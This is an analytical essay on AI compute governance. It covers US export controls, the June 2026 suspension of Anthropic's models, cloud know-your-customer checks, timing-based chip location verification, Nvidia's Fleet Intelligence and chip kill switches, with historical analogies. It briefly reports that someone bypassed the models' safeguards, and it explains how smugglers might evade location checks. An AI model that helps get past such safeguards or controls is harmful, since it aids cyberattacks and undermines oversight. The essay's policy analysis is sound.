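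In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a model developer instead of its hardware suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that on 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Reports suggested that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown security flaws and write software to exploit them.

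Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

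A developer can obey such an order almost immediately. It can also see what people ask its models to do, so the department could have required it to block dangerous requests. Instead, the letter restricted access by nationality, which cut off hospitals and banks in allied countries along with any attackers. The safeguards Anthropic added before restoring access targeted what people used the models for.

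The chip rule, by contrast, does not restrict most of the world's customers, and it operates slowly, through licence applications. But BIS gave itself a similar shortcut in the new rule, which lets it notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular shipments. BIS used this power to stop Anthropic.

### Who gains power from the controls

The controls deny computing to some states, and they also give the US government power over nearly everyone else who wants computing. Washington can delay or refuse any licence, or attach conditions to it. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting other officials. Chip designers outside certain allied countries now need US approval before a factory can make their most advanced chips without a licence, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel.

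The government will also learn much more, which strengthens what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. A chip seller must now collect information about each data centre's customers and be able to give it to BIS. It must also file monthly reports on its shipments to American companies in the five named countries.

American cloud providers gain too. Google can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. A control intended to stop diversion could therefore leave South-East Asia's computing with fewer companies, more of them American. BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that it can inspect and punish American companies more easily, but even reliable Malaysian companies have to wait for a licence.

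A small number of officials in Washington hold this power, and they do not always agree. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the Megaspeed listing to avoid worsening relations with China.

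The White House has traded export controls for other things before. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists. It suspended the change for a year that November, after trade talks with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). If officials can exchange a security rule for a trade concession or a share of revenue, the rule gives them bargaining power whether or not it improves security.

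Nvidia may also have influence over the government. Trump said publicly that Huang's return mattered to America's economic security, and Vice President JD Vance called the board to urge his return. Nvidia also gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, but no public evidence shows that it did. Congress can hold hearings, and companies can comment on the rule or challenge it in court, but most of these checks operate after the decision.

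### Whether the controls slow China or build up its rivals

BIS justifies the remote-access rule on the grounds that China and other adversaries could use large amounts of computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or change the military balance. If computing determines how many AI workers a state can run, as Davidson and colleagues suppose, even a partial shortage of computing limits what its army or police can do with AI. Chinese companies rent computing abroad and smugglers risk prison, which suggests that chips inside China are scarce or inferior.

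Tests of Chinese models give some support to the view that China is still behind. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded six or seven times. The gap may have causes other than a lack of chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it is narrowing.

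Critics argue that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to about half and encouraged Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia would profit if the controls ended, but the argument does not depend on Huang's motives. A Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has a good reason to buy from Huawei, and those purchases help fund Huawei's next chip.

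China's response to the H20 and H200 complicates both positions. If China had turned to its own chips only because the controls made Nvidia's unavailable, Chinese companies should have bought heavily once Washington allowed it. Instead, their government held them back. This suggests that Beijing now wants independence from American suppliers even when they are willing to sell, so relaxing the controls may do little to slow Huawei. The earlier controls may have helped to produce that attitude, and Washington could not easily undo that harm.

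Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The example supports the critics, but Europe's Galileo began initial services only in 2016, and China completed BeiDou only in 2020. A state that controls a technology may therefore keep its advantage for many years before others develop their own. Chips may take at least as long to replace, because the controls also keep China from buying the machines that make the best ones.

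### The position of other countries

Countries that make neither leading chips nor leading models must accept rules that other countries write. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing used to develop and run the most advanced AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. After the Fable 5 suspension, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

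The five countries on the new list are expected to help enforce it. BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and further chip limits on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures may be useful to Malaysia's government, but it has little choice about when to require them.

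Cooperation has not always been mutual. According to RedState, Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while asking the United States for help tracing server shipments, and two people familiar with the case told reporters that the US gave little help. Huang is now in China.

China objects to the whole system. Its foreign ministry called an earlier set of US listings "typical hegemonism", according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. Many smaller countries have hedged against a sudden American withdrawal by using Chinese models with openly published weights, which they can download and keep running on their own machines. But they still need chips to run these models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next version.

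## Customer checks and chip location verification

Restricted companies can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, counting each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Researchers have proposed that cloud providers check who rents their chips, and that chip designers add a feature for checking where the chips are.

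### Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on large cloud customers, similar to the identity checks banks must make before opening an account. A provider would verify the identity of anyone who rented more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the checks covered developers of the most advanced models but not most customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer rents and suspend access at any time.

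The following year Heim and colleagues set out four roles for providers: securing models against theft, keeping records of who used how much compute, verifying customers' identities and some of their claims about their work, and enforcing the rules by restricting customers who break them. The paper compares providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Record keeping adds little to a provider's power, since the provider already has most of the data for billing, but enforcement adds much more because a provider could refuse to run a model whose developer lacked a required licence.

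A provider can verify how much compute a customer used from just the number of chips, the hours they ran and how busy they were. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers. That comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold for reporting a training run under President Biden's 2023 executive order. If the developer split the work equally between two providers, each would see only 6 × 10²⁵, so someone would have to combine their records.

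The pattern of use also helps a provider distinguish training a model from running a finished one. A training run usually keeps the same chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while demand for a finished model rises and falls with its users' working day. None of this requires the provider to read the customer's files. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove more about its work, for example that it had run a particular safety test. The chips would run the job in a sealed area that even the provider could not read, then produce a signed statement confirming the test. Heim and colleagues think this needs further research.

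Know-your-customer checks would do little to stop the interior ministry that reads the opposition's messages. The ministry could give its real name, the provider would confirm it, and its computing job might fall far below a threshold meant for the most advanced models. The checks work better against customers who hide their identity, such as a shell company renting chips for a banned firm. They would not cover anyone who uses a developer's finished model without renting chips, because the paper's scheme excludes such services.

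### The US rule proposed in January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order.

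Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in force, so the department could still have finalised the identity-check requirement without the reports on training. The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly overlaps with those checks because it makes chip suppliers find out how foreign data centres check their customers.

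Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough compute to train the most advanced models. Checks that cover only foreigners cannot detect an American company or agency trying to seize power. Including Americans, however, would give the government a list of every large AI project in the country, including those of its critics. Heim and colleagues also warned that developers might move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments adopted the scheme.

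### How a reply time limits a chip's location

A data centre's walls block GPS signals, which are also easy to fake. The leading alternative to GPS measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and using a new random number each time prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

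Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. Therefore:

*greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out mainland China.

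The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that someone has moved the chip. Someone trying to cheat the check can add delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make a smuggled chip look closer, they would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

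CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of chip location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

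Location verification would cost little, and Nvidia could easily afford even the highest estimate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the American research institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so new servers may not be necessary.

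### What a location check leaves out

A chip's location does not show who is using it. In November 2026 Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even if the count was right, Chinese companies could have been renting the chips.

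A chip's location also does not show what its user is doing. The ministry's chips would pass every check as long as they stayed in its own country.

The method also fails when a chip is offline. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that chips in a shipping container or a warehouse cannot reply, and a smuggler can keep them off the internet after they arrive. The only sign of trouble is then a missing reply, which could also come from an honest owner disconnecting its chips for security. IAPS suggests using timed replies as a first alarm and following up with video or an inspection. A central registry of chips would also help, because inspectors could look up who should have the missing ones.

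Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive check, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. The check does not reveal their location, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This could suit a government that refuses to disclose where its data centres are.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

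Nvidia announced its monitoring software, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A data centre operator installs a small program that sends Nvidia's cloud service data such as each chip's temperature, power use, workload and errors. The program also collects signed evidence of a chip's identity and internal software, which Nvidia compares with the expected values. Nvidia offers this identity check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so operators cannot use it on H100s.

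It is less clear how the software establishes location. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's position from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. PC Guide reported that the estimate would be about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. But Nvidia's description of the released product does not mention measuring these delays. Nvidia says that users can view their chips in groups enrolled at the same site. If the location depends on what the operator enters, a dishonest operator could enter a false one.

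Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud providers in South-East Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in Commerce Department audits. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

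Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that refuse. The software cannot switch off a chip, so Nvidia's main threat is still to decline the next order. That may persuade a neocloud that wants Rubin chips during a shortage, but it would not deter a shell company that plans to resell one shipment and disappear.

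The software covers more than 100,000 processors so far. If all were B200s, 100,000 would match about 230,000 H100s in total processing performance. That is less than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what smugglers had taken into China. The operators also volunteered for monitoring, so they are unlikely to be the smugglers.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check on exported advanced chips. As drafted, the bill would allow checks through data centre inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says on-site audits would protect data centres with no internet connection. The bill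 would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The bill's sponsors said from the start that the technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed computer chips and now cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November weakens the industry's claim, but no one has tried the method at scale on owners who want to defeat it.

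By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both houses had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval was needed had approved it on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Nvidia might therefore be able to comply with something like Fleet Intelligence, even without timed replies.

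### From locating a chip to stopping it

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that, in addition to tracking chips, he wanted rules to prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. He now plans a separate bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

Such a licence could expire. The chip would contain a clock or a counter and would stop, or slow down, unless its owner installed a new signed licence in time. A remote shut-off would work the other way round, with the chip running until it received a signed command to stop. The two differ most when a chip is offline:

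| | What the supplier or government can do | If the owner disconnects the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Learn roughly where the chip is | The chip keeps running, and the missing reply is a warning |
| Expiring licence | Refuse to renew | The chip stops when the licence runs out, unless someone delivers a new one by hand |
| Remote shut-off | Send a command to stop | The chip keeps running, because the command cannot reach it |

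A smuggler could block a shut-off command by unplugging the network cable, but the chip would still stop working when its licence expired. Expiring licences are riskier than shut-off commands for honest owners, because a hospital, for example, could lose its computing if the licensing office made a mistake, suffered a cyberattack or closed for a week. A longer licence reduces this risk but gives a smuggler more time to use the chip.

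Either method would let a chip seller cut off computing that a customer already has, as a cloud provider can. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act did not require kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

### Privacy, security flaws and foreign buyers

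A timed reply reveals little about a customer, since it contains only the chip's identity and a rough distance. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects far more, including how busy a developer's chips are, which could show when the developer starts training a new model. Nvidia's other customers would like to know that, and its investors might too. Nvidia says that the customer manages the data and can inspect the software's source code. Separating location verification from workload monitoring would protect customers more, because the software could then send regulators proof of location without sending Nvidia anything about workloads.

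The objection about security flaws applies more strongly to shut-off switches than to location checks. When China questioned Nvidia in 2025, the company called secret backdoors "dangerous vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated" (Taipei Times, 2025). An attacker who broke into a location system could learn where chips were or make false reports, but one who obtained the key to a shut-off system could stop hospitals, banks and armies in many countries at once. Nvidia was referring to hidden features, and a published feature that outsiders could test would be safer, but hostile intelligence services would still target any key that could stop millions of chips.

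China's cybersecurity regulator has asked whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems. Timed replies do not require such access, as Transformer notes, but Beijing has some reason for suspicion. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said officials were discussing possible "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking. A chip that can prove its identity to a server also has part of what an operating licence would need, and Foster openly wants to add the licence.

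Nvidia fears that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips and turn to Huawei. The lost sales would probably come from countries that can buy both American and Chinese chips, such as Malaysia or the Gulf states, rather than from China, where Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue. Few of these countries are likely to leave over a location check for now, because Huawei's chips are worse and harder to get in large numbers. A shut-off switch is a stronger reason to leave, because a government that could lose its computing in a dispute with Washington would have good reason to pay more for inferior chips, just as Europe paid for its own satellite navigation.

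### Who would command a shut-off

If Nvidia alone held the switch, it would have the kind of power Elon Musk had when he decided whether Starlink would work near Crimea, but over data centres in most of the world. If the US government held it instead, there would be some public accountability, but only to Americans. The government could use the switch against smugglers or to win a trade concession from an ally.

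The danger inside the United States is just as serious. A president who controlled a switch could stop other people's chips, leave his own running, and within minutes gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Without a switch, he would have to send soldiers to each data centre, and some of them might refuse.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, suggests dividing control over the use of compute for risky training runs among several parties, so that none of them can decide alone. This is practical because a chip can be built to accept an instruction only if enough of the parties have cryptographically signed it.

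For a switch, the five parties might be the chipmaker, the Commerce Department, a court, the government of the country where the chip is, and an international body. Requiring more signatures makes a chip harder to shut off by command but easier to stop by withholding a licence renewal. If four of the five must sign, any two parties can block a shut-off command, but any two can also stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence. To protect owners equally well, a renewal should need only two signatures, so that four parties would have to refuse before the chip stopped.

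Which parties must approve a cut-off matters as much as how many. If the chipmaker, the department and the court are all American, the US government may get all three approvals by pressuring one company and one judge. Including the host government protects its hospitals from a foreign cut-off, but it also gives a repressive government a vote on whether its own police lose their chips. Requiring more parties to agree also slows the decision, which is a serious drawback if someone is using the chips for an attack.

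A law could also divide authority without cryptography by requiring the government to show a judge its evidence, notify the owner, and hear an appeal before disabling a chip. This resembles Microsoft's procedure with the Israeli military, except that a judge would decide instead of the company. But officials could disobey the judge and disable the chip anyway, unless the chip required the judge's signature before it would shut down.

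## Where the historical comparisons fail for computing

A chip that stops working without a new licence has no close historical counterpart. A gunpowder merchant, for example, could not disable a musket he had sold. Even chips without this feature differ from guns, oil and tabulating machines in ways that sometimes make the supplier matter more and sometimes less. The table compares computing with these earlier cases, as well as with a research reactor that Canada supplied to India and the ball bearings that Sweden sold to Germany during the Second World War.

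| Case | Suppliers | Substitutes | One-off or continuing supply | What the supplier could see | Routes to concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and powder, West Africa | Traders from five countries | Another trader | Guns lasted, powder ran out | Little inland | Strengthening the buyer |
| Texaco's oil, Franco | Several, but few that gave credit | Hard to get without cash | Continuing | Deliveries, and the enemy's tankers | Strengthening, choosing between buyers |
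| American oil, Japan | One dominant country | Oilfields it could seize | Continuing | Quantities and some military uses | Strengthening, then leverage |
| IBM machines, Nazi Germany | One main supplier | Paper card indexes | Continuing leases and cards | Often what the cards recorded | Strengthening |
| IBM computers, South Africa | At least two | A British rival | Equipment and service | The purpose of systems it designed | Strengthening |
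| Polaroid film, South Africa | Several | Other film | Continuing | Little beyond its distributor | Strengthening |
| Cisco equipment, China (alleged) | Several for standard equipment | Few for customised systems | Equipment and updates | The group that police were targeting | Strengthening |
| Microsoft's cloud, Israel | Three large providers | Amazon, Google or its own servers | Continuing | Bills and emails, not files | Strengthening |
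| Starlink, Ukraine | One with enough capacity | None at the front | Continuing | Where terminals were | Strengthening, leverage |
| Reactor, India | A few countries | A reactor of its own, later | One-off | Little, without inspections | Strengthening |
| Ball bearings, Germany | One main foreign supplier | German bearings and redesign | Continuing | Types and quantities ordered | Strengthening, weakly |
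| AI chips | One with over 80 percent | AMD, Google, Huawei | One-off, with repeat orders | Very little after delivery | All three possible |
| Rented computing | Three large providers and many small ones | Another cloud with spare chips | Continuing | Amount and rough type of use | All three possible |

In these cases, a supplier's leverage depended on whether the buyer could quickly find a substitute, not on how much the supplier knew. Starlink needed to know only a terminal's location to cut it off. Cisco allegedly knew whom the Chinese police were looking for, but might have had little power to stop them.

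### Chips serve almost any purpose

A merchant who sold muskets to a raiding state could guess how it would use them. A company that sells AI chips to a government has much less basis for a guess, because the same chips can forecast the weather, read X-rays or search intercepted messages. Refusing to sell chips also does more harm to innocent users than refusing to sell muskets did. A chip seller is therefore less likely than an arms dealer to be able to prevent a particular abuse.

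Computing's versatility also gives the seller more leverage. A country that cannot buy muskets has a weaker army, but one that cannot buy computing may also have less productive companies and worse hospitals.

A government can restrict the most advanced AI chips without stopping sales of phones or cars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an estimate that these chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

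### Chips last, but fall behind

Franco's army burned the oil that Texaco supplied during the Spanish Civil War, so it depended on further shipments. Chips keep working after delivery, so a chip seller has less influence than an oil company over a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

The chip seller regains some influence over several years, because its customers need newer chips to keep up. Marciniak contrasts AI processors, which are quickly replaced by better ones, with the optical fibre that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s, which remained useful after many of those companies failed. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used for training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that matched the leader today but could get no more chips would have a quarter of the leader's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two.

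Falling behind in computing matters most when states compete with each other. A police force that reads its own citizens' messages needs only enough computing for that job, and its chips remain just as useful when a foreign army gets better ones. Refusing to sell new chips is therefore less effective against repression than against a military rival. A cloud provider can cut off either customer immediately, so its decisions matter more than an oil company's if the customer cannot quickly move to another cloud.

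The durability of chips also affects the risk that a refusal to sell them will provoke a war. Japan's leaders could estimate the month when their fuel would run out. A country that cannot buy chips has no such deadline, though it may fear falling further behind each year, as Japan's naval planners did. Conquest would also be a poorer substitute for buying chips than it was for buying fuel. An invader who captured TSMC's factories in Taiwan would still need foreign machines, spare parts and cooperative engineers, although it might be satisfied with denying the chips to everyone else.

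### Who stands between the chip and the arrest

A trader sold muskets directly to the ruler whose soldiers used them, but Nvidia's chips may pass through several companies first. Nvidia may sell them to a server maker, which supplies a cloud provider. The cloud provider then rents them to a developer, which trains a model that a ministry uses to decide whom to arrest. Companies at several stages can refuse, so Nvidia's decision matters less. But the extra stages offer little protection if many companies compete at each one, because the ministry needs only one willing company at each stage.

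The ministry can bypass the developer by using a model with openly published weights. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter is only one routing service, but the figure suggests that many customers find such models good enough. If the ministry does too, open models make its computing supplier more important, because that supplier may be the only outsider able to refuse it.

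A government may also need fewer people to use AI than it needed to use earlier technologies. Muskets needed soldiers, and tabulating machines needed clerks to punch a card for every person. Some of those people could refuse or sabotage the work, as René Carmille did in occupied France. If AI replaces them, as Davidson and colleagues fear, control over compute becomes one of the few remaining checks on a ruler.

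The Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, gives an idea of how much human work machines can already replace. Listening to that much audio once would take 100,000 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each. With software that transcribes and searches recordings, a much smaller staff can use them.

In the historical cases, people still planned the airstrikes and made the arrests, so those cases don't show what happens when machines do this work too. This difference may increase the supplier's importance more than any other, but the evidence for that is mostly forecasts.

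### Canada's reactor and India's bomb

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips with nuclear technology. In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in the nuclear device it exploded in May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and so claimed to have kept its promise.

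After Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, India kept running the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor until 2010 and built a larger research reactor itself. A chip seller cannot take back what it has delivered either, but chips fall behind within a few years, whereas CIRUS ran for 50. Running CIRUS also gave Indian engineers experience they could use in building the next reactor, while a country learns little about making chips from owning them. A chip seller therefore has many more opportunities to refuse a sale than Canada had, and each refusal is harder for the buyer to overcome.

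India's test led seven supplier countries, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports and become the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their agreement addressed the problem of customers refused by one seller going to another, which the gunpowder merchants never solved.

Belfield argues that a similar agreement on chips would need fewer participants. Each dual-use (civilian and military) good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement among a few governments could cover them.

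The comparison is sound for lithography and advanced chipmaking, but not for rented computing, which many more companies sell. Belfield proposes that countries accept international inspections as a condition of importing the best chips. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield acknowledges that some critics consider the treaty unfair because it allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. This objection would be stronger for chips because almost every part of an economy can use them.

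### What inspectors could verify

IAEA inspectors can weigh and sample nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and better software does not make that amount much smaller. By contrast, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today might take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, so a training compute limit fixed at today's figure would miss it.

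Belfield describes a proposal for inspectors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run might fail to answer in time, which could expose the run without revealing anything about the content of the chip's work. The challenges would not reveal what a police force did with chips it had openly reported. A busy chip shows only that someone is using it, whereas highly enriched uranium is itself a warning of a possible weapons programme.

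Some critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI is software. Belfield replies that training a leading model still requires huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. The reply is convincing about who can create such a model, but not about who can use it. A finished model, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and someone who steals or downloads it can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed for training. Suppliers could therefore plausibly help control large training runs, as the nuclear comparison suggests, but they would have a much smaller role in controlling what people do with the trained models.

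It also suggests that an inspection system would take a long time to build. The IAEA began work in 1957, but countries did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

### Swedish ball bearings and the German war economy

A supply that looks like a chokepoint can prove replaceable. During the Second World War, American planners believed a shortage of ball bearings could cripple German war production, because aircraft, vehicles and machinery all needed them. The Swedish company SKF was Germany's largest foreign supplier. Its subsidiary in Schweinfurt made 60 percent of the bearings produced in Germany, according to the US government history *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Sweden*.

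The Allies bombed the bearing plants at Schweinfurt and pressed Sweden to stop exporting bearings to Germany. During the war, Time magazine reported that the raids might have put the German plants out of production, and that Germany now relied on SKF in Sweden for more than half of its supply. Later figures for SKF's share are far lower. Germany used about 100 million bearings a year and made nearly 90 percent of them itself. SKF provided up to 70 percent of the imports, which would be about 7 percent of all the bearings Germany used.

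The raids did serious damage at first. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), which reprints the official summaries of 1945, puts Schweinfurt's output in September 1943 at 35 percent of its level before the bombing. But the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid and did not return for four months. Germany used that time to spread production among other sites. It also redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings and drew on its large stocks. Production had recovered by the autumn of 1944, and the investigators found no evidence of "any measurable effect on essential war production".

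In September 1943 Sweden agreed to reduce its exports of bearings, but this agreement also left a gap because it did not restrict the special steel used to make them. An SKF subsidiary then agreed to supply Germany with 30,000 tons of that steel, which largely made up for the lost bearings. The United States made a similar mistake when it restricted sales of AI chips but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad.

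Allied officials did anticipate one form of substitution. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, they aimed to stop Germany from changing its Swedish orders after the raids or getting the year's deliveries early. In April 1944 the United States also agreed to buy $5 million of SKF's output to keep it from Germany. Sweden did not stop all bearing exports until that October, when Germany was already losing the war. The case is therefore good evidence against denying supplies late and only in part. It does not show what a complete cut-off in 1940 would have done, though Germany's own production suggests that the country could have coped.

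Oil was much harder for Germany to replace. Its synthetic fuel plants made an average of 316,000 tons a month before the Allies began bombing them in May 1944, and 17,000 tons that September. The plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and the Allies bombed them again whenever workers repaired them. In early 1945, Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no fuel.

AI chips are more like ball bearings, because their owners can stockpile them, move them, or redesign software to need fewer of them. An advanced chip factory is more like a synthetic oil plant. It is hard to hide or divide into small units, and it needs machines that only ASML makes. A government therefore has fewer ways to work around restrictions on chipmaking equipment than restrictions on finished chips.

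### How remembered cases exaggerate the supplier's power

Historians and journalists are more likely to write about a supplier if its goods seem to have changed the outcome. Suppose 1,000 companies each make one sale of equipment to a police force, and 50 of those sales lead to serious repression. If writers describe 40 of those 50 sales and 10 of the other 950, 80 percent of the published cases will involve repression, even though only 5 percent of all the sales led to it.

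This selection problem affects most of the cases in the table. Hochschild wrote about Texaco because its oil seemed to have helped Franco win. A company whose refusal to supply changed nothing is less likely to be written about. Such cases may show that a supplier can concentrate power, but not how often suppliers do so. Whatley's work on gunpowder has less of this problem because it uses annual figures for more than a century, including years when more powder did not lead to more captives.

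Abuses can also go unreported, since suppliers to secretive police forces may never face leaks like those at Microsoft. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how often supplying technology leads to repression while missing some of the worst examples.

Beliefs held at the time are also an unreliable guide. Allied experts thought Germany could not continue the war without Swedish iron ore, partly because of the ore's high quality. It provided 40 percent of Germany's iron in 1939 and 1940. American officials calculated in 1942 that replacing it would require another 20 million tons of poorer ore and 10 million tons of coal and coke. This calculation estimated the extra material Germany would need, but did not show that Germany had no substitute. The historian Gerhard Weinberg later concluded that stopping the ore would not have ended the war, because Germany had other sources.

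People who call AI chips indispensable may also be overstating their importance. Nvidia, its competitors and officials who want tighter controls all have reasons to emphasise it.

### What could replace American chips

Chinese chips already replace Nvidia's for some purposes, as Huawei's share of the Chinese market shows. In 2024, Belfield described Chinese self-sufficiency as "years if not decades away". That may still be true of the best chips, because China still cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. But a police force or an army can use inferior chips for many tasks, so a country can resist some American pressure without full self-sufficiency.

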